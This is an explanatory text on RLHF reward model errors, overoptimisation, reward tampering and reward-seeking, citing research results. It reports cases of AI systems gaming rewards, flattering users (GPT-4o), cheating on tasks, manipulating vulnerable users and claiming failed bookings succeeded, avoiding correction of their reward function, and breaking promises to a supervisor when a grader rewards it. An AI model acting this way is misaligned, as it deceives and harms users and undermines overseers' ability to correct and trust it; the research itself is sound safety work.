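In a simple example, a language model gives one of three kinds of reply to a prompt. Before training, 30 per cent of its replies are good, with a true reward of 1, and 69.9 per cent are poor, with a true reward of 0. The other 0.1 per cent are garbled and also have a true reward of 0. The reward model scores good and poor replies correctly but gives garbled ones a 3. This error could easily arise because a thousand comparisons would include only about two garbled replies.

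A standard test would probably miss the mistake too. On fresh replies from the reference policy, the average error is 0.003, and the reward model picks the better reply in 99.9 per cent of the pairs where one is better. Yet a policy that simply maximised the learned reward would write nothing but garbled replies. With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales, which gives these results:

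| β | Good | Poor | Garbled | Learned reward | True reward | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 69.9% | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 53% | 46% | 1% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 21% | 12% | 1.03 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 0.25 | 9% | 0.4% | 91% | 2.81 | 0.09 | 6.03 |

The divergences are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Weakening the penalty helps until β is about 0.5. Weakening it further keeps raising the learned reward, but the true reward falls below its starting value, which is overoptimisation.

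The test error is 0.003 in every row because it is measured on replies from before training. The average error on the last policy's replies is 2.7. Designers care about the trained policy's regret, which is how far its true reward falls short of the best possible. A low error on old data does little to limit regret if the old data contain hardly any of the replies the new policy will write.

### Which errors do damage

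*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies reward errors by their effect on policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy step by step to raise its expected reward. The paper analyses a simplified policy with one prompt and exact gradients. In the simplest case, each reply has a score, called a logit, that determines its probability. The logit changes at a rate equal to the reply's current probability times its advantage, which here means its reward minus the policy's current average reward.

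An error in a reply's learned reward does little harm if the reply still scores below average, because training makes such replies rarer anyway. The exception is when the reply is actually the best one. An error on a very rare reply also has little effect at first, because the reply's tiny probability multiplies its advantage.

Shang and colleagues' guarantee is consistent with the example of the garbled replies because it covers a limited training time, while the table shows where training would end up. The guarantee also requires the misjudged replies to have a small enough starting probability, and this limit shrinks exponentially as training time increases. With feature vectors of length 1, an error of 2, and a tolerated change of 0.05 in the policy's probabilities, the limit is 1.8 per cent for a training time of 0.1 in the paper's units, and about two in a million for a training time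 of 1.

Some reward model errors help training. Suppose a policy writes a mediocre reply, worth 0.6, half the time and the best reply, worth 1, only 1 per cent of the time. Its other replies are worth 0, so the average is 0.31. The mediocre reply's logit grows at 0.5 × 0.29 = 0.145, and the best reply's at 0.01 × 0.69 = 0.0069, about 21 times slower. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre reply a 0, the average drops to 0.01. The mediocre reply's logit then falls, and the best reply's grows faster than before. Shang and colleagues prove that attraction to mediocre replies can stall training for arbitrarily long. They also find that rewarding partly correct answers can backfire when the policy is much more likely to write them than fully correct ones.

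Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it gives the better reply a higher score. This measure counts all misrankings equally. Shang and colleagues tried versions of it that give more weight to harmful errors, and these usually predicted the results of RLHF better, though the correlation could still be weak.

Even a perfectly accurate reward model can be a poor one to train on. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes one that ranked every reply correctly but gave them all similar scores. A 2.8-billion-parameter language model trained on it did worse than the same model trained on less accurate rewards. When scores are close together, every advantage is small, so each update changes the language model only slightly.

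### The Pong agent that didn't try to score

Christiano and colleagues found an early case of a reward model failing as the policy changed. In one test, they used artificial comparisons, so human error played no part, and collected them only at the beginning of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't score any. It kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

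Their explanation is that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward because the policy's behaviour had moved away from the behaviour in the comparisons. An untrained Pong player mostly loses points, so clips of its play presumably show a lot about losing points and very little about winning them.

Collecting comparisons throughout training solved the problem. Christiano and colleagues asked for many comparisons early on, then reduced the rate by about half each time the number of steps doubled. For Atari games, they also trained the reward model on clips of random play before the policy started learning, because a policy that started with an untrained reward model might learn something it would never unlearn.

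The drawback of updating the reward model during training is that the reward function keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods partly because these work well with a changing reward. For the robotics tasks they also had to adjust a bonus that encourages exploration, since an agent that has stopped exploring may not discover which behaviour now earns a high reward. A changing reward also makes progress harder to measure. If the average learned reward rises from 2 to 3, the policy may have improved, or the latest reward model may just give the same behaviour a higher score. Designers can tell which by scoring old and new behaviour with the same reward model.

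### Measuring overoptimisation

Measuring when the true reward starts to fall would take a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and measured the gold score as they optimised against each proxy.

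They used two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without training the policy further. Its divergence from the original policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 2 nats for n = 20 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

Let d be the square root of the divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score closely followed

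$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),$$

with constants a and b fitted separately for each method. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

For best-of-n, the gain peaks where its derivative, a − 2bd, is zero. This happens at d = a/2b, where the gain is a²/4b. One of the paper's captions gives a/2b as the maximum score, but by the formula it is the distance at which the maximum occurs. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, or n ≈ 147. The gain is back to zero at d = 4, though reaching this distance would take about 24 million samples. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain there is b times that distance.

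One of their prompts is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among ten samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among a hundred, it was a sentence about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Scores for individual questions are noisy, and the gold model is evidently unreliable on riddles too, since it scored the potholes answer above "A sponge".

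Policies overoptimised less against larger proxies. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones didn't. The size of the policy made less difference than Gao and colleagues had expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters improved less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score, but both reached their highest scores at almost the same divergence from the initial policy.

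Random noise in the proxy can't explain the decline on its own. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the true reward rises on average by a fixed fraction of a point for each extra point of proxy score. That fraction is one half if the true reward and the noise have equal variances. The proxy score then overstates the improvement, but the average true reward never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to replies unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in those data, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

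The gold model, which acted as the judge in this experiment, received the same text as the proxy, so overoptimisation is a separate problem from raters who can't see everything. The gold score also can't be used to detect errors that people make when they label, and Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

### How far to go with a given number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues didn't find a simple rule for how the amount of data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. For M comparisons and a divergence of at most K nats, they prove that the gain in true reward, Δ, satisfies

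$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, and p is the probability that a reply is a suitable candidate for a given prompt.

The best of n draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average, so each further improvement requires many more draws. A policy limited to K nats can gain at most σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, so the policy cannot use them to identify the best of a larger group. The lower of these two limits bounds the policy's gain.

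The rule implies that the divergence budget should grow like ln(pM). Doubling the number of comparisons adds ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, to the budget. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 adds 6.2 nats but raises √(ln M) by only 40 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 replies per prompt. A line in √(ln M) explained about 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in these peaks across ten settings. For the smallest proxy, a line in ln M fitted about as well, so those results don't determine the exact form. Both fitted far better than lines in M or √M.

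These tests involved no policy training, only best-of-n and a reweighting of existing replies that imitates the optimum under a KL penalty. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so part of the benefit may come from a wider range of prompts. They located each peak using the gold score, which developers don't have for a real task.

Gao and colleagues calculate that repeated retraining should raise the peak. They assume that developers split a total distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model for each, that a and b stay the same, and that the distances add up. The final gain is then bd ln k higher than with a single stage. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 4, a single stage gains 1.2 and four stages gain 4. Gao and colleagues didn't test this, and they expect the formula to fail when the stages become very short.

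### Does the KL penalty keep a policy safe?

In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. It made the policy stop moving sooner but did not change the gold score the policy reached after moving a given distance. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Another difficulty is that the reference policy is usually trained to imitate people by predicting what they write. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ask whether a policy that stays close to the imitation also stays close to the people. Small KL divergences don't guarantee this, because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that puts two towns within two miles of each other if each is within a mile of a third.

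In their example, people never take a certain action, while the imitation and the new policy each take it 1 per cent of the time. The divergence of the people from the imitation is −ln 0.99, about 0.01 nats, and the divergence of the new policy from the imitation is zero. But the divergence of the new policy from the people is infinite, because the new policy sometimes takes an action that people never take.

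Here the new policy is at least no worse than the imitation. Theorem 1 concerns a policy that becomes much worse. It assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of people's behaviour and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The argument has four steps:

1. Something happens for the first time, such as an unfamiliar kind of request. Call this event E.
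2. For every explanation of people's behaviour, there is a rival program that makes the same predictions until E. After E, it predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward. No past data can count against the rival, because it has predicted everything equally well.
3. The rival's program is only Δ bits longer (Δ now stands for a length). The extra code has to describe E, the reward function and a target value, and carry out a search. The rivals together therefore hold at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight.
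4. The imitator gives every course of action after E at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-maximising policy gives it. The divergence of that policy from the imitator is therefore at most Δ ln 2 nats.

This cost doesn't depend on how long the policy runs after E, or on whether the people would ever have acted that way. More training data hardly helps. Simple events that have never happened before become rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

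The theorem matters only if earning nearly the maximum reward is bad, as Cohen and colleagues argue it often is when the reward is imperfect. It proves that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. Δ may not be small in practice. Code for a search could easily take more than an extra 100 bits, and 100 bits would already allow a divergence of 69 nats, so the theorem doesn't show that a budget of 10 or 20 nats is unsafe.

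Cohen and colleagues tested such budgets with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The policy wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the original model wrote the student's. A separate program rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the policy received that rating as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the policy's design limited its total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

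The teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too, and an empty reply earned a neutral reward of 0.5. Empty turns are short, so many fit into one conversation. The policy used most of its budget in the first few turns, and once the pattern was in place, Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With a 20-nat budget, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for even more turns. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the original model's teacher over the 20-nat policy 89 per cent of the time and over the 10-nat policy 85 per cent of the time.

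A divergence of 10 nats allows a policy to always do something that the reference model does once in 22,026 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even this many real conversations include a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the policy diverged more from human behavior than from the reference model's imitation of it. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, because Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator and the high reward for silence was not what made it simple. The experiment also used a crude reward and only a few training runs.

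In practice, divergence should be counted over the whole conversation. A budget of 20 nats over 256 tokens looks harmless because it is less than 0.08 nats per token. But when Cohen and colleagues lengthened conversations without raising the total budget, empty turns were at least as frequent as before.

### A reference policy that asks for help

As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of the most plausible explanations of people's behaviour and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. Suppose three explanations assign action A probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 1, and action B probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0. The imitator takes A with probability 0.7 and never takes B. With the remaining probability of 0.3, it asks a person what to do.

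If the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the people, so limiting the first also limits the second. If the people never take an action, the imitator gives it a probability of zero, and any finite limit on divergence rules it out.

Nobody knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues think that an ensemble of models might be a step towards one, but they hesitate to recommend it where mistakes could be catastrophic. The method also needs people on call, although in theory the requests for help become rarer over time. If the policy has to stay close to human behaviour, it may never do much better than people.

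### When the error has a heavy tail

The KL penalty can also fail because of errors in the reward model, even if the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. Whether the penalty fails in this way depends on how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

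Suppose a policy raises the probability of a reward above t to 10/t. This adds at least about 10 to the average reward, since each of those rewards is larger than t. How far the policy must move from the reference policy to do this depends on how rare such rewards were under the reference policy.

| t | New probability | Divergence if the old probability was t⁻³ (heavy tail) | Divergence if it was e⁻ᵗ (light tail) |
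|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

If the learned reward has a heavy tail, the policy can raise its average reward while barely diverging from the reference policy, by producing extremely high rewards very rarely. If the true utility has a light tail, such a small divergence can't change its average by much. The average learned reward can therefore be arbitrarily high while the true utility is no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

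They also prove a more hopeful result for light tails, but it needs stronger assumptions.

| Result | Assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, Theorem 1 | An ideal Bayesian imitator, a new event that is easy to describe, a reward with a short program | Some policy earns nearly the maximum reward for a fixed cost in divergence |
| Kwa and colleagues, heavy tails | A heavy-tailed learned reward and a light-tailed true utility, which need not be independent of the error | Some policies earn any learned reward at almost no divergence, with no gain in utility |
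| Kwa and colleagues, light tails | Light-tailed error and utility that are independent of each other, with no upper limit on utility | As the penalty weakens, the best policy's true utility grows without limit |

The assumption most likely to fail is that error is independent of utility. In the garbled-reply example, the error is bounded, so its tail is as light as possible, but it occurs only on worthless replies. Utility in that example also has an upper limit. The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails, so they think a similar dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall.

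They tested two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on random sequences of tokens, and the larger one also on text from a chatbot. Most of the reward distributions appeared light-tailed, though one was ambiguous. They then searched for sequences that the larger model overrated. The best they found was so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They couldn't search all possible sequences, so an extreme error may still exist.

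Designers can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but the cap may distort the goal. A trading program with capped rewards, for example, would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### GPT-4o's flattery and GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well in automated tests, and the users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release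 checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update anyway.

This is the company's own diagnosis, and the company didn't publish an experiment that isolates the new reward's effect. But the diagnosis fits the pattern of a measured reward rising while something unmeasured got worse. The trial wasn't an independent check because it also relied on users' approval.

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete half the time. In June 2026 it reported that the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. A score can therefore depend heavily on whether the check detects cheating. Because this result comes from an evaluation, it doesn't show that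 a faulty reward taught the model to cheat. However, a training run that used the more lenient check as its reward would reward cheating.

### Signs to watch during training

The most direct sign that a learned reward has stopped tracking the goal is that it keeps rising while the results of fuller inspection don't improve, as in the example with garbled replies. The inspectors need more information or time than the original raters had, or they may repeat the same mistakes.

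The designers are also more likely to find garbled text by reading the highest-scoring replies than by reading a random sample. When 1 per cent of replies are garbled, a random sample of 20 has less than a one-in-four chance of including any. But the garbled replies have the highest learned reward, so if the designers generate 500 replies and read the 20 with the highest scores, they will almost certainly find some. They can then add comparisons that include garbled replies and retrain the reward model before training the policy any further.

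Disagreement within an ensemble, such as the set of reward models that Christiano and colleagues trained, is an easier sign to check because it needs no new human judgements. If three models agree about ordinary replies but score a garbled one 3, −1 and 0, the training data don't determine how garbled replies should be scored. Agreement is weaker evidence that the scores are right, because all the models may have learned that longer answers are better and would then all overrate an answer that is far too long.

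Designers should also track the policy's divergence from the reference policy, measured over whole replies or conversations, and inspect more replies when it rises suddenly. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a limit that suits one method may not suit another. Even low divergence doesn't prove that a policy is safe, since Mixtral's silent teacher stayed within 10 nats. Recording where in the conversation the divergence occurs can also help, because high divergence in the first few turns followed by almost none suggests that the policy has switched to a simple pattern that the reference model would also continue.

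## When the policy can influence the rater or the reward computation

Some policies can engage in reward tampering, which means changing the process that produces the reward, either by altering the program that calculates it or by influencing the people whose comparisons train the reward model. By contrast, a policy that writes garbled replies exploits an error in the reward model without changing the model.

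The standard assumption is that r(o, a) is a fixed function that no action can alter, which rules out tampering. But when the reward is learned, its parameters depend on people's comparisons of the policy's own behaviour, and the policy may be able to influence those people.

### Inputs, function and feedback

Everitt and colleagues separate tampering from ordinary gaming of a badly specified reward. An agent tampers only if it interferes with the reward process itself, which it can do at three points.

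| What the agent interferes with | Example | Path from action to reward |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function's inputs | An agent covers its camera lens with pictures of diamonds | action → sensor → observation → reward |
| The reward function | A bug in a game lets the agent run its own code and set the score | action → function's parameters → reward |
| The feedback that trains the function | A robot forges an update from its manufacturer | action → feedback → function's parameters → reward |

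The delusion box is an extreme case of interference with the reward function's inputs. In the 2021 revision of their paper, Everitt and colleagues count forged feedback as tampering with the reward function, because it works by changing that function.

The paths in the table come from causal influence diagrams, which use squares for the agent's actions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing directly affects another, and a dotted arrow into an action shows what the agent knows when it acts. In the diagram the designers hope for, every path from an action to a reward goes through the state of the world, so the agent can get more reward only by changing the world.

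Everitt and colleagues use two rules to find incentives in a diagram. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to a reward. If every path from the variable to a reward passes through the agent's later actions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. For example, a robot that uses a map only to decide where to go may have a reason to make the map more accurate, but not to falsify it.

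A diagram can prove that an incentive is absent, but not that one is present. For example, if a reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, the agent has no reason to change it, even though the diagram contains a path from the agent's actions to the reward function.

### Scoring the future with the current reward function

Another version of Everitt and colleagues' diamond grid adds rocks, which the designers don't want in the goal area. At each step, the agent receives

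$$R_t=\theta_{\text{diamond}}\times(\text{diamonds in goal area})+\theta_{\text{rock}}\times(\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

The parameters start with the wrong values, −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects them to +1 and −1. The grid also has two squares that reverse the sign of a parameter when the agent steps on them. An ordinary reward maximiser sets both parameters to +1 and collects both kinds of object. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it receives 2 per step for a result the designers would score at 0.

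One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to have the agent judge all future states by its current reward function. At step k, it maximises the sum of R(s_t; θ_k) over future steps instead of R(s_t; θ_t). Reversing a sign no longer helps, because θ_k is already fixed when the agent acts.

The agent's behaviour then depends on what it assumes about its own later actions. Suppose it still has the wrong parameters and ten steps remain. A short route to the goal area passes the user and leaves eight steps to earn reward, while a detour around the user leaves five.

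An agent that anticipates the correction predicts that, after meeting the user, it will push in a diamond instead of a rock. Its current reward function scores that at −8 and the detour at +5, so it avoids the user and keeps the wrong reward function. An agent that plans as if it will always follow its current reward function expects +8 from the short route, so it walks past the user, receives the correction and pushes in a diamond.

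Designers who want to be able to correct the reward need the agent that ignores future changes to it, but those more worried about accidental damage to the reward function may prefer the agent that protects it. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that common algorithms already differ in this way. Q-learning, which estimates values as if the agent will always take the best action, may naturally ignore such changes. Some versions of SARSA, which uses the actions the agent actually takes, may take them into account.

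The guarantee for the agent that ignores changes to its reward function has two conditions. The function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can inspect it, the agent might gain from changing it to persuade them that it will cooperate. The reward must also depend on the state of the world, not on the function's own parameters. Even when both conditions hold, an agent that cares only about its current objective may make a later one impossible to achieve, for example by destroying diamonds before anyone tells it that they matter.

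Ordinary RLHF comes fairly close to this remedy. Each policy update scores behaviour with the current reward model and gives no credit for how that behaviour will affect the next one. But this doesn't prevent the policy from influencing the raters. If flattering answers win comparisons, the next reward model will score flattery higher and later updates will reinforce it, even though no policy planned to change the reward model.

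### An agent that can choose what it learns

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), an agent learns its reward function while trying to maximise it. The paper's example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The child earns 10 under the banker reward function and 1 under the doctor function.

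Suppose the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can then choose the reward function by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the reward function it expects to end up with. If asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions, then asking her is the worse action whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because it can then get 10 − 1 = 9, which is more than the 1 available after asking the father.

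A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function R is a fact about the environment, μ, and the agent's history h only provides evidence about which environment it is in:

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

This holds if the parents always agree, since asking either one then reveals the same fact. It fails if the parents' answers are independent coin tosses. In the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child becomes certain of a different career depending on which parent it asks. No single fact about that environment could justify both conclusions. The process is still unriggable, because each parent gives each answer half the time.

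An unriggable process can still reward the wrong behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess agent whose colour depends on a coin toss. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that swaps the two possible reward functions but not the colours. The two reward functions remain equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the agent is now rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

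They tested these ideas on a small grid, where the agent loses 0.1 per step and has to walk to a parent to ask. For comparison, they trained a second agent whose reward function is whatever the mother would say if asked, and they treated her answer as correct.

| What the parents would say | Type of process | What the ordinary agent learns to do | Reward by its own measure | True reward | True reward of comparison agent |
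|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | Asks the mother, then becomes a banker | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Riggable | Becomes a banker without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin tosses | Unriggable but influenceable | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, equally likely to be either | Uninfluenceable | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

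In the second row, the agent can predict that any parent would say "doctor". It doesn't ask, because its reward is an average of the two functions until it hears an answer, and half of 10 is more than 1.

The comparison agent uses a general remedy, which is to base the reward on a hypothetical case that the agent's actions can't affect. Suppose designers tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function someone writes in an envelope an hour from now. The agent could write one itself. It would gain nothing by doing so if it were told instead to maximise the function the person *would* have written had the agent never been switched on. Everitt and colleagues describe the same approach, with the agent predicting the feedback it would have received under a fixed, safe policy.

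The agent then needs an accurate model of events that never happened, and it may ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under the safe policy. The alternative is to treat feedback as evidence about what the user really wants. The designers then have to specify how the user's wants lead to feedback, including feedback the agent has corrupted. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent seeking evidence might forcefully interrogate the user.

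Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. This is a difficulty for RLHF, because collecting new comparisons during training fixed the Pong agent that never tried to score. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two remedies, so that an agent uses an uninfluenceable learning process but plans as if nobody will change that process. The agent then has no reason to stop people from replacing the process if it starts to cause problems.

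### People whose preferences change

A reward-learning process can be uninfluenceable only if there is a fact about what the person wants for it to learn. If the agent's actions can change what the person wants, there may be several such facts, one for each version of the person.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) represents a person's current preferences by a parameter θ and gives each θ its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), where s′ is the state the action leads to. The same step can then be good by a person's current preferences and bad by their later ones. The paper compares eight natural definitions of what an aligned agent should maximise and finds that each either fails to prevent undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical.

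Suppose an app is helping someone learn the piano over two days. Each day, it can set exercises or offer easy games. The person originally values a day of exercises at 6 and a day of games at 3. After one day of games, their preferences change, and they value a day of games at 10.

| Preferences that count | Exercises | Games | App's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those at the start | 6 + 6 = 12 | 3 + 3 = 6 | Exercises |
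| Those on each day | 6 + 6 = 12 | 3 + 10 = 13 | Games |
| Those at the end | 6 + 6 = 12 | 10 + 10 = 20 | Games |

Counting later preferences gives the app a reason to make the person easier to please. Counting only the original preferences avoids this but ignores people who change their minds for good reasons, such as a beginner who discovers that they would rather improvise than play scales. The designers could allow only actions that every version of the person would approve of, but an app that followed this rule strictly would do very little, because almost any useful advice might change somebody's preferences.

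A rater who has spent months reading a chatbot's answers may have come to like its style. The comparisons record only the rater's current preference, so a designer can't tell from them alone whether that preference should count. The designer could ask people who have never used the chatbot to judge the same answers, then decide which group's judgement to use.

### Experiments with users' approval

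Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model trains on ratings from its users instead of paid raters. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already gone through safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the simulated users gave some conversations a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the model trained on those ratings before the next round. The conversations grew out of 128,000 starting prompts in four settings:

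- In therapy-style chats, users wanted support for a harmful habit.
- In booking chats, the booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see the error.
- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to try something harmful.
- In political chats, users asked questions that revealed their opinions.

When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged harmful habits, agreed with extreme political views and left out the risks of harmful choices. In the booking chats, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk users out of travelling.

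Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users give sensible ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and give it to them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

An example with invented ratings shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose vulnerable users rate harmful encouragement 0.9 on average and good advice 0.4, while other users rate them 0.1 and 0.8. Giving everyone harmful encouragement would earn an average reward of 0.116, and giving everyone good advice would earn 0.792. Encouraging only the vulnerable 2 per cent and advising the rest well would earn 0.802. The model's input reveals which kind of user it is talking to, so the model can gain reward from vulnerable users without losing any from the others. Designers who watch the average would see it rise by only 0.01.

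Adding safety examples to the training data didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using a language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

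These experiments show what training can do with a given set of ratings, but not how often real people give such ratings. Targeting may also have been easier than it would be in practice, because the descriptions of vulnerable simulated users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues admit that the advice setting was unrealistic. The 2025 GPT-4o update later provided a case with real users' ratings, although OpenAI described the problem as general flattery, not the targeting of a minority.

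### Does training produce an agent that aims at reward?

Much of the theory of tampering is about agents that choose whatever action leads to the most reward. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes that training produces such agents. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. For example, an agent trained to eat pizza would be a reward optimizer if it chose the reward signal over the pizza. A later note limits his claim to policy gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, such as PPO and REINFORCE.

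These methods make the actions the policy has taken more or less likely, depending on the reward that followed. They can't directly reinforce an action that the policy never tries. If a policy tampers with its reward once in a billion episodes, a training run of a million episodes has only a 0.1 per cent chance of including a case of tampering. The policy may learn to do the task instead, because doing the task earned reward.

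This objection doesn't apply to the experiments of Williams and colleagues. Their model occasionally produced a slightly more encouraging reply, users rated that reply highly, and training made such replies more common. None of this required the model to have a goal of gaining approval or a representation of where approval came from.

The objection also doesn't rule out a policy learning to aim at reward. When a model trains on thousands of tasks with different graders, a policy that works out what each grader rewards will do well on all of them, and it may apply the same skill to a new grader. A network can also learn to plan for reward internally, even if the algorithm that trains it does no planning. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum post, cites the writer Gwern, who disagrees with Turner and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning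 algorithms.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for reward-seeking, which they define as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. The first copy's texts described graders that reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, that prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's texts reversed these preferences. If the first copy then used list comprehensions 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the "grader gap" would be 50 percentage points.

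They applied this to several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while preferences between other authorities stayed comparatively flat. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. Whether it kept the promise depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, much more so late in training than early on.

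To check the method, Højmark and colleagues measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit faulty rewards. Its gap on list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

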